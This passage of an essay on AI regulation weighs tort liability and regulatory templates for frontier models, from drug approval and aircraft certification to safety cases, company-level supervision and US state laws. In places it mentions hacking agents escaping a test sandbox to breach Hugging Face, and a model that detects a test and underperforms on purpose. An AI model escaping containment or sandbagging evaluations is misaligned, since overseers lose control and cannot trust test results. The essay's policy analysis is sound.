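| Unsuitable place | Favours strict liability if the test can reach outside networks | Little relevance |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Doubtful, because tests also reveal dangers | Probably not |

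The main obstacle to strict liability for chatbots is that they are in common usage. Driving kills far more people than blasting does, but most people drive and expose one another to the risk, so courts require proof of carelessness. A plaintiff could argue that running a leading chatbot is uncommon because very few companies do it. The third *Restatement* rejects a similar argument about gas and electricity. A single company may operate a town's mains, but the mains serve nearly every building, so the activity is in common usage. Chatbots have become common in much the same way.

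An escaped hacking test easily meets that factor, but it could still fail the one on reasonable care, as the leading case on dangerous chemicals suggests. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid, leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable. He thought negligence law was adequate because the chemical had not eaten through the car and the leak was apparently caused by carelessness. He also stressed that strict liability concerns dangerous activities, not dangerous substances. A high hazard classification for a model would therefore not be enough by itself to establish strict liability.

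OpenAI could apply Posner's reasoning to the Hugging Face breach. Its staff had missed or misjudged several warnings, which makes negligence easier to prove and strict liability harder to justify. Hugging Face could answer that nobody yet knows how to contain such agents reliably, so some risk would have remained even with good care. That answer will become stronger if more agents escape from developers that took every reasonable precaution. For strict liability, the third *Restatement* also requires a highly significant risk of *physical* harm. Stolen credentials would not meet that requirement, but a test that could shut down a hospital or a power station might.

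Much depends on how broadly a court describes the activity. "Operating an AI model" is commonplace, while "running hundreds of autonomous hacking agents with their safeguards off" is rare. The narrower description is better because it identifies the conduct that creates the unusual danger. But it leaves out the public release of very capable models, which worries many supporters of strict liability most. A model can be new and unusually dangerous when it is released, then be in common usage a month later.

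### Can the threat of damages prevent a catastrophe?

Damages give a developer too little reason to prevent harm that exceeds what it can pay. Suppose a developer has assets of $20 billion, and its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $2 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so its expected liability is only $20 million a year. A company concerned only with money would have reason to spend only a hundredth of what prevention is worth to society. Ordinary insurance does not solve this, since insurers also limit what they will pay.

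Supporters of liability reply that developers respond to the prospect of being sued long before any judgment. Sharkey bases part of her case on this effect, and the Future of Life Institute's bill gives it as a reason for legislation. The chatbot cases offer some evidence for it. OpenAI announced plans to improve its safeguards on the day the Raines sued. Thubron reports that it later stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, but relaxed some restrictions on mental health a month afterwards. The lawsuit's effect is hard to separate from that of the publicity, and the changes came only after a death. Still, a developer that faces dozens of similar claims can estimate what further injuries will cost, and has good reason to prevent them.

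If a catastrophe is unprecedented, developers have no earlier claims to learn from. To address this, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) letting courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The developer would then pay, while it still had money, for the uninsurable risk it had taken, and it would know in advance that a near miss could be very expensive.

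Basing punitive damages on how much worse a near miss could have been would make liability reflect the risk of catastrophe, but American law would have to change considerably to allow it. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for the actual harm. If rebuilding some servers cost $5 million, even nine times that amount would be trivial compared with the risk of a catastrophe. Juries would also have to estimate how likely the worse outcome had been, which experts dispute. A near miss leads to a lawsuit only if somebody finds out about it and can trace it to a model.

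The threat of liability should therefore make chatbots safer, since the injuries they cause are frequent enough to predict and small enough for a large company to pay for. It protects much less against an epidemic or an attack on infrastructure. It still helps there, because a developer may not know whether its next accident will be small or enormous, and many of the same precautions prevent both.

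Some plaintiffs now ask courts for more than money. In September 2026 Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Two months later a group of non-profits sued in San Francisco to block five leading developers from further developing the most advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The non-profits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about harm to the community's health and enjoyment. Such an order could prevent harm that nobody could compensate. But the judge would have to decide how safe a model must be before development could resume, without a regulator's technical staff or an agreed test.

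## Which existing regime would be the best template for a new law?

A legislature, unlike a judge, can pay for a technical staff. It can also borrow from regimes whose regulators have spent decades working out who should test what, and when. The main candidates are drug approval, aircraft certification, chemical registration, dangerous-goods classification, and the safety cases that operators write for hazardous sites. Each works because its industry meets certain conditions, and frontier AI meets only some of them. For now the safety case is the best template, because it requires developers to justify their own tests and doesn't depend on the regulator already having good ones. It would work better in a law that applied to developers as companies instead of to one model at a time.

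### What drug approval needs in order to work

In 2023 Gary Marcus, a retired professor and AI commentator, told a congressional hearing that AI needed a regime like the FDA's. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what that would take. It defines approval regulation by two powers that reinforce each other. The regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. Because the company needs the regulator's consent, it has to run trials the way the regulator wants, and it usually tests more than it otherwise would. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so even a rich one has good reason to cooperate with the agency that will judge its next drug. The same incentive could work on AI developers, which release new products much more often.

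A drug company tests a molecule on animals, then on healthy people to check for basic toxicity, and then on patients to find out whether it is safe and effective. The FDA reviews the results before the company may sell the drug. Once the drug is on sale, the FDA can demand more trials, change the label or withdraw its approval.

The FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients into one estimate of a drug's risk because the drug is the same molecule in every patient. A model changes with fine-tuning and new tools, so an accident with one version may reveal little about another. Unapproved products are also a bigger problem in AI. A drug that fails its trials is usually harmless in storage, but a thief could use an unreleased model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for large training runs, or for the data centres that store their models,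 as well as for release.

The regulator must also know who the companies are and see what they do. This is easier with drugs, because companies register the molecules they test on people, hospitals help to run the trials, and insurers generally pay only for recognised treatments. Frontier AI partly meets this condition. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, and training uses so much computing power that data-centre owners could notice and report it. But cheaper methods could increase the number of developers, and some might move to countries with weaker rules. AI also has no inspection workforce similar to the more than 60,000 bank examiners that American agencies employed in 2022.

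Testing is the biggest difficulty. Most of the ways a drug can cause harm are familiar. Researchers have studied liver damage for decades, for example, so they know how to detect it and estimate its probability, and trials usually include enough patients for ordinary statistics to work. Experts can name some possible disasters from frontier AI but can't assign them probabilities, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, only partly helps because testers look for failures they can already imagine. Financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis had the same weakness. Their designers did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

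Modern drug approval grew out of a disaster in 1937, when the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of a common treatment for strep throat after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, opens with this story and suggests that AI may now be in a similar position. But chemists in 1937 already knew how to test a medicine for toxicity, and a laboratory found the poison soon after doctors reported deaths. Congress only had to make companies run the tests, whereas no test can yet establish that a frontier model is safe.

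Carpenter and Ezell think the most serious obstacles to FDA-style approval of AI models are that the tests and restrictions would be hard to enforce and, perhaps more important, that AI evaluation doesn't fit a system built on large samples and well-defined risks. They don't think approval is impossible, because the FDA's powers also developed gradually. A 1906 law let the government remove medicines from sale, Congress added review before sale in the 1930s, and companies have had to prove effectiveness only since 1962. The system still has gaps. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, but had completed only 26 of them five years later. Carpenter and Ezell also concede that learning from experience is dangerous if society can't recover from an early disaster.

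### Certifying a model like an aircraft

*Certified Safe* is more optimistic, mainly because its template is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An aircraft maker consults the FAA while still designing a new type. They agree on what the aircraft must be able to do and which ground and flight tests will show it. If a prototype passes, the maker can produce and sell aircraft of that design.

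A new Federal AI Administration would supervise models in five stages:

1. The developer discusses its plans with the agency and reports how much computing power it intends to use. A model that needs more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations enters the process.
2. The developer applies for permission to train the model. It describes the design, predicts how the model's abilities will grow, and shows how it will prevent accidents and theft. For a major project, a board of officials and independent experts decides.
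3. During training, the agency lists the requirements that the model must meet before release, and the developer plans experiments to test each one. The list is called the certification basis.
4. The developer runs the experiments on the finished model, and the agency checks the results.
5. If the model passes, the agency sets conditions for its use and for monitoring it after release.

This approach would address harm that occurs before release, which product-safety statutes mostly don't cover. The agency could have questioned OpenAI about its unreleased research model before the company trained it. The process also fits how developers already work, since they, like aircraft makers, move from a design to a very expensive prototype and then to testing and release. Few models would be large enough to need review, so a small expert staff might be able to handle them.

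The weak point is the certification basis. The proposal lists this among its main challenges because the agency would need specific, complete and demonstrable requirements, and reliable experiments for each. The FAA can write such a list because engineers know a lot about how wings and engines fail. An AI agency could meet every deadline and inspect every data centre and still certify a dangerous model if its list omitted an important requirement.

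The FAA's record includes a failure of this kind. *Certified Safe* praises an industry with two deaths on American commercial flights since 2010, despite more than ten million flights a year. That figure predates a collision near Washington that killed 67 people in January 2025, and it excludes accidents abroad. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, a type the FAA had certified, crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Flight-control software had repeatedly pushed their noses down, and American prosecutors later charged Boeing with deceiving the FAA about how that software worked. Aircraft certification still has an excellent record, but the crashes show how much it depends on what the manufacturer tells the regulator about new software, which is all that a frontier model consists of.

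The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is another weakness. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that training is no longer the only source of a model's capabilities. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which performs better when it has more computing power to reason about each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. It is also unclear which computation to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a failed training run, or abandon a technique that didn't help. The same model could fall above or below the threshold depending on whether this work counts, and a company that wanted to avoid review would choose the method that kept its model below.

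*Certified Safe* would let the agency include smaller models with unusual features. This exception is sensible, but officials would have to recognise that a new technique is important before they have seen what it can do.

### "No data, no market"

Chemical registration requires less judgment from officials before a sale. Under REACH, a company must register each substance it makes or imports at one tonne or more a year. It must supply more information at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes, because larger quantities generally expose more people. The European Chemicals Agency checks that the registration is complete, but doesn't first decide whether the substance is safe. It examines some registrations in depth later, and the EU can then restrict a substance or require companies to get permission to use it.

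A similar register of frontier models would be fairly easy to set up. Each developer would list its models, including those it used only internally, and submit their test results, security measures and known incidents. Regulators would then know which models existed, and could compare companies that tested for the same danger in different ways. They could also learn which tests predicted later problems. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that lighter rules on registration and reporting could provide the knowledge that an approval regime would need.

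However, REACH relies on standard methods, so two laboratories that measure the same property report comparable figures. AI developers' documentation is inconsistent, and some important tests may leave no record. An official could confirm that a developer had filled in every section of a form without learning whether the answers were good. Developers also don't always understand their own records, as the Hugging Face breach showed. The regulator would need staff to read the data and the power to act on what they found.

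Tonnage has no exact equivalent either. The number of copies is a poor measure for a hosted model, because one provider can serve millions of people. The number of users would be a better measure for everyday harms such as bad medical advice, but it would be little help in assessing an unreleased model that a few researchers were using to attack computers.

### Grading a model like a poison

Dangerous-goods classification has a narrower purpose, which is to grade a hazard so that people know how to handle it. For poisons that someone might swallow, the UN's model rules use the LD50. This is the single dose, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, that would be expected to kill half of a group of young rats within 14 days. A lower figure means a stronger poison. The rules assign poisons to three packing groups:

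- Group I, for an LD50 of 5 mg/kg or less;
- Group II, for more than 5 and up to 50 mg/kg;
- Group III, for more than 50 and up to 300 mg/kg.

A poison with an LD50 of 20 mg/kg therefore belongs in Group II. In the standard packaging test, a Group II container has to survive a fall of 1.2 metres, compared with 1.8 metres for Group I and 0.8 metres for Group III.

A regulator could try to grade AI models in the same way. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can complete a 32-step attack on a computer network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later saved version of the model finished it in 6 of 10. For example, Group I could contain models that succeed in more than half of their attempts, Group II those that succeed in more than a tenth and up to half, and Group III those that succeed less often but at least once.

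| | Claude Mythos Preview | Newer checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attacks | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Group on this result | II | I |
| 95% confidence interval for the true success rate | 7% to 65% | 26% to 88% |
| Groups that the interval includes | I, II and III | I and II |

Ten attempts are too few to assign either version to a group with confidence. Even if the two were equally capable, a gap at least this large could appear by chance in about a quarter of such comparisons. A tester would need about 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

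More attempts would make the figure more precise, but it would still mean little until the regulator had fixed the test conditions, including the version of the model. A chemical's LD50 stays the same from year to year, whereas here two checkpoints with the same name fall into different groups. The class would have to apply to a particular checkpoint, and the developer would have to repeat the test after any update that might change the result.

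Another condition is whether the model's safeguards are on. The UN rules deal with a similar problem when a manufacturer dilutes a poison. If a mixture has one active ingredient and nobody has tested the mixture itself, its LD50 is the ingredient's LD50 divided by the ingredient's share of the mixture. At 10% strength, the poison with an LD50 of 20 mg/kg becomes a mixture with an LD50 of 200 mg/kg and moves to Group III. At 5%, the LD50 is 400 mg/kg and the mixture falls outside all three groups.

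No such formula exists for AI safeguards. A filter that blocks 99% of known attacks doesn't make a model a hundred times safer, because one person who finds a way past it can tell everyone else. The regulator should therefore grade the model with its safeguards off, and separately test the protected version that customers use. If the developer publishes the weights, only the grade without safeguards counts, because users can remove them.

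The computing budget matters most. Toxicologists find the LD50, the dose that kills half the rats, but the attack test measures how often a model succeeds with whatever budget the testers allow. A closer equivalent would be the computing budget at which a model completes half of its attacks. A model that needed less computing power would be more dangerous, just as a poison with a lower LD50 is.

The regulator would also have to decide how many attempts to assume an attacker can make. If attempts are independent and 30% succeed, an attacker who makes ten has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. With a 60% success rate, three attempts give a 94% chance. The difference between Groups I and II would then mostly be how much an attacker has to spend. But a failed attack may alert the network's defenders, so the test must also specify whether anyone is defending the network. It must also specify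 which tools the model may use.

If a regulator fixed all this, a class could be useful. A model that completes the attack shows that it can, but one that fails may have detected the test and underperformed deliberately. The class would cover only cyber attacks, so biology would need its own test. The UN rules test a poison's effects when it is swallowed, touched or inhaled, and use the worst result. A regulator could likewise group models by their worst result across tests, then attach duties to each group, such as stronger protection for the weights or checks on who may use the model.

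### The argument for safety cases

In 1988, explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Britain then required operators of offshore platforms to write a safety case, as a public inquiry had recommended. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that such accidents made people question the older method, under which companies followed detailed design rules. A company could obey every rule without considering whether the whole system was safe.

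Britain has similar requirements for dangerous sites on land, and they depend on what a site holds. An operator with 25 tonnes of chlorine has to send regulators a safety report whether or not it sells any chlorine. A new law could likewise cover a developer that held a dangerous model's weights, even if it never released the model.

Buhl and colleagues, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, sketch a case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use. It has four parts:

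- The scope describes the model, its safeguards and its users. It allows for a year of improvement in tools and prompting, and for some further training. Once the model goes beyond those allowances, the developer has to write a new case.
- The objective is that the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths stays below one in ten million a year.
- The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause such harm even if it tries. Experts define the abilities that would be necessary, and the developer argues that the model doesn't have them.
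- The evidence includes test results, outside red-teamers' reports and a forecast of how users might improve the model after release.

Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that it would be good enough for a real model. No developer could prove its objective from experience, because 95% confidence that disasters happen less than once in ten million years of operation would require about 30 million years of operation without one. The case therefore depends on the quality of its argument, and the reviewer's job is to find the weakest step.

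If the law sets a fixed rule, such as requiring a named test, everyone knows what to do, the regulator treats companies alike, and outsiders can see whether the regulator is doing its job. But such a rule is useful only if the regulator knows that the test reduces the danger. Developers also have little reason to do more than the rule requires, and it may be out of date before officials can change it.

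According to Buhl and colleagues, safety cases are preferable when good rules are hard to write, companies know much more than regulators, and the risk is high. It also helps if there are few companies and they can afford the work. In 2024, they judged that frontier AI probably met most of these conditions, but said only that the risk might be high. Astra's cyber tests and the Hugging Face breach have since made it easier to accept that the risk is high, at least for cyber attacks.

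The breach also suggests that a safety case is most useful for identifying in advance what should make a developer stop testing. Before running ExploitGym, OpenAI could have written a safety case that included the claim that the agents could not reach the internet, citing its validation of the sandbox as evidence. A reviewer might well have accepted that claim. But the safety case would have identified the claim as essential, so when staff saw agents on the internet in late May, OpenAI should have stopped the tests until it had a new argument.

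Safety cases have drawn serious criticism. Some engineers think they create false confidence, because it is very hard to write a good one and hard to detect when one is bad. Most practitioners consider them effective, but there is little direct evidence that they prevent accidents. Their length, technical detail and partial secrecy can make it hard for the public to check the regulator's decisions. A reviewer who relies on the company's explanations may also become too sympathetic to it.

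A regulator can reduce these problems by publishing its reasons and gradually replacing judgment with rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and closely monitoring how developers apply them. More of the requirements should become specific as regulators and developers learn which practices work. This approach assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's methods than at writing detailed rules. That is probably true for now, but judging is also hard, as METR's investigators found with OpenAI's records.

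In nuclear power and some other industries, an operator can't get a licence until the regulator accepts its safety case. This is also a form of approval regulation, but it differs from drug approval mainly in who has to work out what evidence would be convincing. The FDA tells companies a great deal about what trials to run, while an operator preparing a safety case chooses its own evidence and has to defend that choice.

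### Regulating the company

All five templates regulate a product, a substance or a site. In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the developer instead. Their sample text would cover any company that had spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous year, or planned to spend that much in the current one.

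One proposal compares AI developers to banks. It makes sense for the FDA to regulate individual drugs because a manufacturer rarely does anything that makes a pill more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's management can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. A frontier developer resembles a bank because it keeps running its models, changes them, and uses them alongside other systems.

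Some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to keep a powerful new training method secret, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might have one model that is very capable of acting on its own and a weaker one that can explain how to make a biological weapon, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. Testing each model separately might also have missed how OpenAI's agents worked together in the Hugging Face breach.

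This approach also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. A covered company would report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found in its models, whatever it called those models, and on the tests it had used. It would also report major decisions made between regular reports. Basing the threshold on spending avoids discouraging developers from looking for dangerous abilities, which a law that applied only to models known to have them would do.

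Companies might try to divide their spending among subsidiaries. Banking and employment law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers that an attempt would be obvious. A harder objection is that a smaller company could eventually build a dangerous model for much less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They think the leading companies would still need special supervision, because the newest dangers are likely to appear there. That is persuasive, but it leaves the law weakest against published weights, which let people outside those companies use what a leading company has built.

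A company threshold determines which companies a law covers, but not what they must do. One option is management-based regulation, which requires companies to find and control their own risks and lets the regulator check how they do so. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is too varied for regulators to set fixed limits in advance. They compare such limits to guardrails, which stay in one place and need no one to watch them. They prefer management-based regulation, which they compare to a leash because it gives companies flexibility but works only while the regulator keeps supervising them.

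Under their approach, a developer would identify how its system might fail, write procedures to prevent those failures, monitor the results and revise the procedures. Regulators or auditors could inspect the records. Coglianese and Crum suggest this approach might have helped in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving car killed a woman crossing a road at night. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her correctly. An outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night.

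Management-based regulation has better evidence behind it than safety cases do. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that made companies plan how to prevent it, and food poisoning fell after the government required similar plans from food producers. Those harms are common enough for researchers to count, but nobody can yet count the catastrophes that an AI management plan has prevented. A company can also follow an inadequate plan perfectly.

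Safety cases address that last problem better. A management plan shows that a company carried out certain procedures, while a safety case must explain why those procedures make the system safe enough. The two can work together, with a management system covering everyday operations and a safety case for each decision that could cause great harm.

### What American states have enacted

California first tried to regulate AI models with SB 1047, a bill covering those that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It would have required developers to plan against "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

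Under California's 2025 law, SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the heaviest duties apply only if it and its affiliates have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly relies on safety plans and incident reports.

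These laws are closer to management-based regulation than to drug approval, because a developer can release a model without the state's approval. They also cover some dangers before release. Their main weakness is that a company largely chooses the standard it must meet. If its plan allows a large risk, following the plan won't make the public much safer.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits, which should help to expose a company that publishes a good plan and ignores it. But a developer can release several models between audits. Requiring a safety case before each major decision would address this. An auditor who compares a company's conduct only with its own promises also can't tell whether it promised enough. For that, the state would need reviewers who could reject an inadequate plan.

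States are also limited in what they can do separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states may count training operations differently, so that the law covers a model in one state but not in another. *Certified Safe* argues that approval would probably have to be federal, since a state could not easily control a model that was available everywhere else.

### A combined design

A legislature can take different parts from different regimes. The most promising combination would cover companies above a set threshold and require them to register their models and report incidents. Before an unusually large training run, a dangerous internal test or a release, the company would submit a safety case, and the regulator could block the activity. Tests of dangerous abilities would supply evidence for the regulator's decision but would not automatically determine it. The regulator should demand the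 strongest safety case before a company publishes a model's weights, because nobody can reverse publication.

This would give officials a lot of discretion, and developers could reasonably complain about delay and inconsistent treatment. If researchers develop tests that are hard to cheat and give similar results in different laboratories, the legislature should rely more on fixed requirements and move closer to aircraft certification. Until then, a certificate based on fixed tests would make a model's safety seem more certain than it is.

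| Template | Problems it would solve | Problems it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | Makes developers test before release and gives the regulator a veto | Needs a stable product, familiar risks and large samples |
| Aircraft certification | Involves the regulator before and during training | Needs a complete list of requirements; a computing threshold can miss capable models |
| REACH registration | Shows regulators what exists and makes developers supply data | Complete data may be poor, or nobody may understand it |
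| Dangerous-goods classes | Grade dangerous abilities and attach duties to each grade | A class depends on the version, safeguards and computing budget, and a low one does not prove safety |
| Safety cases | Adapt to new models and make developers state and defend their assumptions | Depend on skilled, independent reviewers; little evidence that they prevent accidents |
| Entity-based regulation | Covers internal use, security and combinations of models | Misses small developers and people who use published weights; does not itself say what companies must do |
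| Management-based regulation | Requires continuous attention to risks that regulators cannot list in advance | A company can follow an inadequate plan |
| State laws with published plans and annual audits | Make promises public and help to expose companies that break them | Companies largely set their own standards, and audits may come after a release |
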